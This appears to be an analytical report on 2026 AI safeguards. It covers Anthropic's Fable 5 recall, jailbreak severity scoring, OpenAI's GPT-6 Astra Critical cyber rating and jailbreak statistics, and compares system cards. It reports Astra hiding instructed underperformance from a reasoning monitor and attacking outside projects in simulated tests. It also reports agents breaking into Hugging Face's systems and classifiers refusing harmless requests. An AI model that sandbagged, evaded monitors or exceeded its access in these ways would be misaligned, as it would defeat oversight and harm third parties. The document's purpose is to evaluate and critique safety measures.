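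The government's rule seems to have been narrower than the one Anthropic criticized. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Such a rule would not affect most releases, but it would eventually apply to every leading company. One person familiar with the matter called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

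Anthropic's defence was based on marginal risk, as OpenAI's was for gpt-oss. It looked at what the bypass had produced and found that the same output was available elsewhere. The government may have been more worried about what else the bypass could produce, given the underlying model's capabilities. A demonstration on simple flaws can't settle that question. A better test would be to apply the same technique to vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find, and see whether the classifiers stop it. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it didn't describe such a test.

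The report was only hours old, so officials had some reason to be cautious, but they had less reason to set a 90-minute deadline without saying what the problem was. Anthropic couldn't fix a fault that nobody had described to it. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and met no objection.

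### The new classifier

Anthropic trained another safety classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is a static result for one technique. It is good evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't measure how the classifier would do against someone who had studied it and changed the wording. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber restated this as CAISI having independently verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic had not claimed.

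The repair also barely changed what an attacker could obtain. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had shown could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If the finding was harmless, as Anthropic said, the new classifier mainly made Fable 5 less useful. The classifier was worth having if the government was right that attackers might get more from the technique, but the published evidence doesn't show how much more.

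The new filter rejected harmless programming requests more often, and users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic acknowledged the increase in its announcement but didn't say how large it was.

Even a small increase in the share of harmless requests blocked can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose developers send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the Amazon technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of those stops 99 attempts. If it also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it interrupts about 5,000 of them, or roughly 50 for every attempt it stops. That may be worthwhile if each attempt could lead to a serious attack, but it isn't if the attacker could get the same answer from Haiku 4.5.

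### The safety margin

Any classifier has to draw a line through requests that range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or testing a client's network by attacking it, which is normal professional work but dangerous in the wrong hands
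- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
- benign use, such as debugging or fixing known flaws.

Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. To make misses less likely, it sets them to also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

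The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. An attacker who makes a request look slightly more innocent than it is may get past the classifier but obtain only an answer from the probably harmless band. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak. On 30 June, it judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's jailbreak from before the launch, which got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, unless those answers were all low-risk.

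A company that sets a wide margin blocks more harmless requests, which creates more ways to "bypass" its safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous. According to Anthropic, this happened with the Amazon report. With a narrower margin, Fable 5 might have answered the request, and the researchers would have had no bypass to report. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a company with cautious settings may look worse on it than a careless one.

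Anthropic later relaxed the settings. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

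A company can reduce false positives by moving the line between what it blocks and what it allows, or by training a classifier to tell harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately. Moving the line also lets more harmful requests through, which a more accurate classifier doesn't have to do. Anthropic describes doing some of both, and says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, which is a test of typical cases. The announcement shows how much convenience improved, but it has no figure for how well the retrained classifier withstood people trying to beat it, so readers can't tell whether robustness changed.

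In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. The June announcement didn't include how much the new classifier had increased them, so readers can't tell from this figure whether programmers were now interrupted less often than at launch.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The recall showed that companies and governments had no common way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

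An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- *Breadth*: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
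- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill in using AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

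Anthropic may raise the provisional level but not lower it. It may do so if the danger seems greater than the formula indicates, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another one. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the published examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a textbook example of a common attack on databases is rated CJS-0.

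### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw when no other tool could, and then imagines the same jailbreak today.

| Axis | Log4Shell, December 2021 | Log4Shell, now | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else finds it | 0, because every scanner finds it | 0, by Anthropic's tests |
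| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw | Same | Above 0, with several flaws found |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the technique | Same | Probably low, with several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Depends on who knows the technique | Same | Probably high, for such an ordinary request |
| Level | Well above CJS-0 | CJS-0 | CJS-0, if capability gain is 0 |

The entries for the Amazon finding are estimates from the published descriptions, not official scores.

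In the Log4Shell example, the model does the same thing at both dates, and only the available tools have changed. The 2021 case also shows why the level can go up but not down. A technique that finds one flaw scores 0 for breadth, which lowers its total, even though the flaw could put a huge number of computers at risk. Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

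The Amazon finding's rating depends almost entirely on capability gain. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and an assessor gives the technique 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponisation and 4 for discoverability. If capability gain is 0, those six points don't count and the finding is rated CJS-0, or "informational". If another assessor thinks Fable 5's output was slightly better than what Haiku 4.5 or a scanner would produce, and gives capability gain 1, the total rises from 0 to 7 out of 16. A one-point disagreement could therefore lead a government to receive a much more worrying rating.

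Anthropic's tests of other models are good evidence for a score of 0, since even its small model reproduced the exploit demonstration. The scale would have helped in June by focusing both sides on whether other models could do the same. But it would not have settled that question for officials who didn't trust the company's tests, and there was no time to run other tests before the deadline.

### Who does the rating

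Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid foundation but objects to AI companies owning a scale that rates their own models. The author would prefer an independent security organisation to own it, and favours a broader scoring system from the non-profit OWASP, but discloses a personal stake as one of its founding members.

The rule against lowering a level gives limited protection. It stops a company from lowering a CJS-3 to a CJS-2 after adding up the scores, but the company still chooses the scores. In particular, it can choose which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with, and a score of 0 for capability gain ends the assessment. A second assessor with access to the technique and freedom to publish a different score would be a better protection.

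Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's cybersecurity ratings. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the company's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks as open and permissive about publication, though unpaid. The programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is restricted. There are good reasons to keep a recipe for a weapons jailbreak secret, but AI Frontiers suspects that the difference owes more to outside pressure after the recall than to the severity of the risks. The CJS scale also doesn't cover biology, so outsiders have no published CJS ratings to check in that area.

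In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. With a shared system, governments would not have to translate between companies' separate scales. The system would still belong to the companies it rates, although they may judge their rivals' failures more strictly than their own.

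### A baseline that rises

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what attackers can already do without it, and that keeps improving. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, a jailbreak that unlocks an ability available nowhere else in June could score 0 for capability gain by the following January. Its rating would then fall to CJS-0 even if Anthropic had fixed nothing.

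This approach makes sense for deciding what to repair first. Blocking a model from finding Log4Shell today protects nobody, because anyone can run a scanner, and it hinders defenders. The approach makes much less sense for tracking whether the world is becoming more dangerous, for the same reason as the marginal-risk comparison for gpt-oss. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this problem "risk creep", but acknowledged that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

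Another gap in the wording is that Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which might include a rival's model that is easy to jailbreak. If each company could point to the other's weak safeguards, both could rate their own jailbreaks as harmless. Anthropic avoided this in June by saying that other models found the Amazon vulnerabilities without a bypass. The scale should require that no comparison depend on a bypass, and each rating should list its date and the tools it was based on. An assessor could then show Log4Shell's 2021 and current scores side by side, and readers could see that a lower current score meant the jailbreak's output had become widely available, not that it had become safe.

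### Adding scores for risks that multiply

Adding the axes looks like a mistake, because the risks seem to multiply. A technique that gives ten times as much help to a hundred times as many people could do a thousand times as much harm. But if each point stands for a fixed *factor*, adding points is the same as multiplying harms. Suppose one point on any axis makes the expected harm three times greater. For scores g, b, e and d, the harm is then proportional to

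3^g × 3^b × 3^e × 3^d = 3^(g + b + e + d)

Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, so it probably intends this. The method fails when a factor's true value is zero, because 3^0 is 1 and the other axes would still produce a positive score. The stopping rule prevents this for capability gain. The other axes don't need a stopping rule, since a narrow, difficult or little-known jailbreak can still do harm.

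A more serious problem is that a point may not mean the same thing on each axis. In this illustration, going from 0 to 4 for discoverability would multiply harm by 3^4 = 81. But if a technique known to ten people appears on a forum that 100,000 criminals read, the number of potential users rises by a factor of 10,000. The formula would badly understate the effect of the leak. Experts could adjust the points to fit past incidents, but they have few serious attacks with jailbroken models to learn from.

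The same example shows that a rating can suddenly go out of date. A confidential jailbreak gets 0 for discoverability, but once somebody publishes it, its rating has to rise by up to four points, even though the technique is unchanged.

CVSS shows the risk of relying on one number. Resilient Cyber recounts that organisations used its scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker could reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that considers more context. The CJS scale also leaves out the setting. The same technique gets the same rating whether it jailbreaks a customer-service chatbot or an agent that can change a company's live systems. Businesses that use the models would have to adjust for the setting themselves,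 and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

### From "universal" to "critical severity"

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said outside testers had found no universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak".

If "critical" means CJS-4, the new wording covers some cases that the old wording didn't. For example, a narrow jailbreak that exposed a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell would not be universal, but Anthropic could raise its rating to critical because of the damage it might do. Readers who care more about harm than technique would want to know about such a case.

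The new wording is also weaker because it doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks that score below critical. Suppose expert testers spend weeks finding a universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help with almost any attack, and report it to Anthropic in confidence. On axes that run from 0 to 4, it might score 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for discoverability, a total of 9 out of 16. Mitchell reports that only the highest combined scores count as critical, so this jailbreak could well fall short. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had no evidence of a critical jailbreak, even though it could not truthfully say that nobody had found a universal one.

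That doesn't mean Anthropic knew of such a jailbreak in September. But the two statements are about different things, and a reader who takes the second as an update of the first may think the evidence is unchanged when it could have worsened. The discoverability score makes this mistake especially likely for jailbreaks found in official testing, since professional testers usually keep their methods confidential. The score helps in deciding how urgently to respond, but keeping a method confidential has no bearing on how well the safeguards withstood the tester.

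Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by reporting the number of known jailbreaks at each level, who rated them and whether any was universal. A system card could say, for example, "No CJS-4, two CJS-3, one of them universal and since fixed." That would be less comfortable to publish, but much more useful to customers and governments.

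## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than three months after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in the company's own rules. The best-known evidence for its safety is that it refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is for the model without its other safeguards, and OpenAI published much less about how hard the complete product is to break.

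### What the framework says about Critical models

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help
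- given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

Both levels require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs them from development onwards. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard for these safeguards.

The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model. It sets the same test for release, "sufficiently minimize", and the appendix gives examples of suitable safeguards only for High. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 text for not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism matters more at the Critical level, where a failure could do more damage.

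OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the 2025 definition of Critical word for word and mentioned no revised version. OpenAI therefore appears to have released its first Critical model before finishing the framework update. It had publicly described many new protections by then, but outsiders had no written standard for Critical models to compare them with.

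### Slowing down, and the controls inside the company

On 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI can reasonably argue that the rating was still provisional, and that work meeting the stricter rules could continue once it had specified them. But its August posts don't identify those rules as the missing Critical standard.

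OpenAI also paused training more broadly because agents running another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. It stopped certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back its largest training run for longer and says it restarted that run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

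OpenAI's new internal controls include encrypting stored copies of Astra, isolating risky work from the internet, and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company. If the monitor raises its most serious alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

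These controls are meant to guard against the model attacking something without being asked to, a danger that jailbreak tests don't cover. The Hugging Face incident showed that this can happen before a model has any customers.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from long tests in which experts could supervise Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though the test version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

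Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it remembered. On a set of 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended, its best score was 31.5%.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on challenges rated Hard was 17% for Sol and 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any of the seven rated Elite. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

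It is not clear that this result meets a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", since OpenAI's own long tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short, but to its credit it chose the stricter rating. Anthropic, by contrast, reworded its biology threshold shortly before it released Fable 5.

### Two levels of access

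Like Anthropic with Fable and Mythos, OpenAI offers the same model with different restrictions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the general version at launch to defensive tasks such as secure code review, and users could not create exploits with it. Vetted defenders can get wider access through the Daybreak Blue programme, which began with a small group of testers. Individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security.

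| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |
| A broad set of advanced cyber requests | – | 3.5% fully completed |

The last row shows that Daybreak Blue is still substantially restricted. Defenders can use it to find, analyse and patch flaws, and Astra completed all of those tasks in OpenAI's test.

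The 2.4% is a typical-case result, so it doesn't measure what a person could get by disguising the request. The gap between the columns makes a vetted account worth stealing, since a thief would gain much of the ability without a jailbreak. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its list of threats and keeps monitoring vetted users. It makes the model refuse more often for accounts it considers higher risk.

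### What the 91.5% measures

To build the jailbreak test, OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts meant to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. It kept a fixed set of these prompts and ran them on each model with the production safeguards off. The score is the share of prompts for which the model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
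|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The difference in cybersecurity is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 53.9–64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4–94.4% for Astra.

The comparison still favours Astra, because the prompts were written to beat its predecessors. Suppose two equally robust models each fail independently on 10% of a large pool of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that beat the older model, the older model will refuse 0% of them and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme than this, but its effect is visible in the biology results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in this test, yet scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety on severe requests in OpenAI's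 ordinary biology test. OpenAI describes the earlier models' low scores as expected.

Another concern is that Astra might have learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It doesn't give a separate score for that half, but Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts overall. Even if it refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it must have refused at least 83% from the unfamiliar one. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attackers of a similar kind.

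OpenAI also ran a test with adaptive attackers, which could change their approach over several messages. A model passed only if it withstood every attempt within the attacker's budget. Astra again did better than earlier models, and this result is stronger evidence of real progress than the result on the fixed list.

The remaining 8.5% of these prompts, about 1 in 12, got unsafe help from the model without classifiers. This doesn't mean that 1 in 12 hacking requests succeeds in the product, where classifiers can still block the answer. If the classifiers caught 95% of the prompts that fooled the model, for example, about 0.4% would get through (0.085 × 0.05). The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to fool the model may also fool a classifier.

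An attacker's chance of failing can be much lower than 91.5%, because an attacker can try more than one prompt. If eight different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of beating the bare model, at least one would work about half the time (1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 51%). An attacker who already has a successful prompt can use it again.

In its *Path to Astra* post two days before the release, OpenAI accurately presented the 91.5% as an improvement in the model layer of its safeguards. It did not explain that the prompts had been chosen to defeat earlier models, which readers need to know to interpret the 59%.

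### Attacks on the complete system

The system card has less detail about attacks on Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI's automated red team retried old jailbreaks, tested variations of them and searched for new ones. None of the old jailbreaks or variations produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. But the search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

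OpenAI has reported such rounds of finding, fixing and retesting since ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI was still testing the new fixes against adapted attacks when it published Astra's card.

Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra and, unlike ordinary users, could see which safeguard had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that got the model to give forbidden help without weakening its hacking ability. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the companies spent, so we can't calculate a minimum search time like the one for Fable 5's bounty.

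The only figure OpenAI gives for testing effort is an estimated 200,000 GPU hours for one part of the automated testing, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. GPT-5.6 had more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks, but OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, so the smaller number doesn't show that Astra was tested less.

The card also reports no jailbreak test by AISI, whose experts had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. AISI tested Astra's alignment and how easily people could monitor it, but neither test measures resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak test by the same experts would have been the best available check on whether Astra's complete safeguards had improved.

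OpenAI's framework gives examples of how to measure safeguards, including how much red teamers achieve with given resources and how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak. The card includes neither measurement for human attackers. OpenAI wrote a fuller internal report and withheld details that could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the attack methods but not the number of hours red teamers spent. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Without red-teaming hours or repair times, outsiders can't judge how much time and resources it takes.

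The published evidence therefore supports a limited release better than it would have supported giving everyone the abilities in the Daybreak Blue column. Starting with a small group allowed OpenAI to look for problems before many people had access.

### AISI's hardest network

In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack tests, imitated a hardened company network, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

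Progress had been quick. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its earlier, easier 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Three conditions made the attack in the December test easier than it would be for a customer trying to break into a real company. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI has noted that its ranges generally lack defensive software and carry no penalty for setting off alarms.

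Switching the safeguards off was right for a capability test. The lack of defenders and the extra access are more serious limits, because they make the result weaker evidence of what the model could do against a real company, even with its safeguards off.

A rough formula shows how the result relates to the product. Let s be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards for a whole operation, m the chance that the model can then do the job, and d the chance that the target's defenders fail to stop it. The chance of a successful attack is

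s × m × d

AISI's test fixed s and d at 1 and measured m, which was close to 1 on this network. Suppose that 1 attacker in 100 could get past the released product's safeguards (s = 0.01) and that defenders would stop half of the resulting attacks (d = 0.5). An attacker's chance of success would then be 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5%. In this example, a headline saying that ChatGPT's latest model breaks into company networks every time would overstate that chance by a factor of 200.

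The result still matters for the release because a safeguard that was good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be good enough for Astra, even if it is just as hard to beat. Sol's m was apparently near zero on this network, so a jailbreak would have gained the attacker little there. With Astra, every change in s that favors the attacker leads to more successful attacks.

When OpenAI uses the model internally, the capability result is closer to the actual risk, because a model that attacks something without being told to doesn't need a jailbreak. The capability result is also closer to the actual risk if someone steals the weights.

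Press coverage can blur the distinction even when its numbers are correct. Android Central described Astra as reaching the "critical" cybersecurity *threat level*, but OpenAI had rated the model's capability. The article also reported the 100% score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI says reflects Daybreak Blue access and not the default product. It did explain that OpenAI was not releasing an unrestricted hacking tool. However, the phrase "risks in check" in its headline overstates how well the risks were controlled, because OpenAI had announced safeguards but had not shown how long they would hold.

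### "Significantly more robust" and "significantly safer"

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarised the system card in seven points and called Astra "significantly more robust than its predecessors" and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios".

The first claim is well supported for the model itself. It is less clear for the product as a whole, because the system card reports that the reasoning monitor, a later layer of defence, performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

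The tests supporting the second claim mostly cover subjects such as self-harm, violence and the protection of teenagers, though readers of a post about a Critical cybersecurity model could easily take "higher-risk scenarios" to mean hacking. Astra improved on these tests, but several results elsewhere in the card got worse.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score on cyber requests from real chats | 0.983 | 0.970 |
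| Safety score on synthetic cyber tasks for agents | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Harmless biology requests not refused, OpenAI's test | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed, SecureBio's test | 99% | 95.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance caught by a monitor of the model's reasoning | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The cyber declines are small, and OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for them. On a third, more realistic set of agent tasks, Astra's score rose from 0.985 to 0.997. But the first row uses requests from real chats, so it is the card's closest thing to a typical-case result for cybersecurity. Astra became much harder to trick but did slightly worse on those requests, and "significantly more robust" describes only the first change.

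The biology results contradict part of the summary. OpenAI wrote that Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it handled harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. That may be true on average across subjects, but in OpenAI's biology test, Astra refused about twice as many harmless requests. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2%, which may well justify the extra refusals of harmless requests.

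The last row of the table concerns *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the reasoning nearly always caught GPT-5.6 Sol but rarely caught Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly if the model tried to hide it. This weakens any safety argument based on Astra's low scores, including its rating below Critical for biology. However, OpenAI had to instruct Astra to do badly, and didn't report that it does so without being told.

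OpenAI deserves credit for putting this decline in the public summary, where most readers would see it. The company argued that better alignment made the release acceptable anyway. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's evidence on alignment is less favourable. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, so it's unclear how it would behave in a real one. Even so, the claim that Astra was "better aligned than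 GPT-5.6 Sol" needed the qualification "on our tests". OpenAI had already added a warning to the card on 9 September that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. AISI thinks its December result supports the Critical rating for both models.

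The two models' capabilities can be compared on AISI's network, but the 91.5% figure applies only to the older model. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read a model's internal activity, and OpenAI must train and tune these separately for each model. A new version can therefore have weaker protection even if the design stays the same. Anyone deciding whether to rely on GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards needs jailbreak results for that model with its own classifiers on.

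## How system cards of 2026 report the same risks

A business comparing the safety documents for GPT-6 Astra and a rival would find that they cover much the same risks, but the companies run different tests, with different safeguards on, and put the results in different places. The table compares three system cards from 2026, including SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, and SpaceXAI Grok 4.7, so the table is a guide to how the companies report risks, not to their current products.

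| Question | Anthropic, Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 96.94% handled safely | Score of 0.970 out of 1 on cyber requests from real chats | Complied with 0.93% |
| Jailbreaks | Automated attacker completed 5% of short hacking tasks | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts | Complied with 0.04%, 1.0% and 3.9% in three tests |
| Number of attempts | About 100,000 in the public bounty | A fixed set of prompts for the 91.5% | Not given |
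| Static or adaptive attacks | Both | Both | Fixed and updated sets, some over many turns |
| Safeguards | On, but partly tested on a stand-in model | Off for the 91.5%, on in other tests | On for jailbreaks, off for most biology tests |
| Attacker effort | About 1,000 hours in the bounty, days for experts | 200,000 GPU hours for part of the automated testing, no human hours | Not given |
| False positives | Over 95% of sessions had no fallback | Refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests | Refused 0.0% of harmless cyber tasks |
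| Outside testers | Gray Swan, AISI, Trajectory Labs | Irregular, SecureBio, AISI, four red-teaming companies | Scale AI, and unnamed evaluators for cybersecurity |
| Threshold | In words | In words | Mentioned, without values |
| Link from result to decision | Safeguards expected to survive several days of expert attack | Critical rating requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None stated |

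The percentages in the first row don't show which model gives more harmful answers, because the companies tested their models differently. Fable 5 mishandled about 3% of ordinary harmful requests, and Grok 4.6 complied with about 1%. Anthropic left out the standing instructions that its chat app adds. SpaceXAI used its own requests, in six languages, with intentions that ranged from obvious to well hidden.

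The jailbreak row is even less comparable. SpaceXAI's lowest figure, 0.04%, is an average over a collection of known and internally discovered jailbreaks, and an average over many attacks is a poor measure of what the best attack can do. The older Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of the same kind of attack, yet it was one of the two weakest models in FAR.AI's tests, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against those two. These results can both be right. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and a 0.73% success rate across 10,000 jailbreaks would mean 73 of them work.

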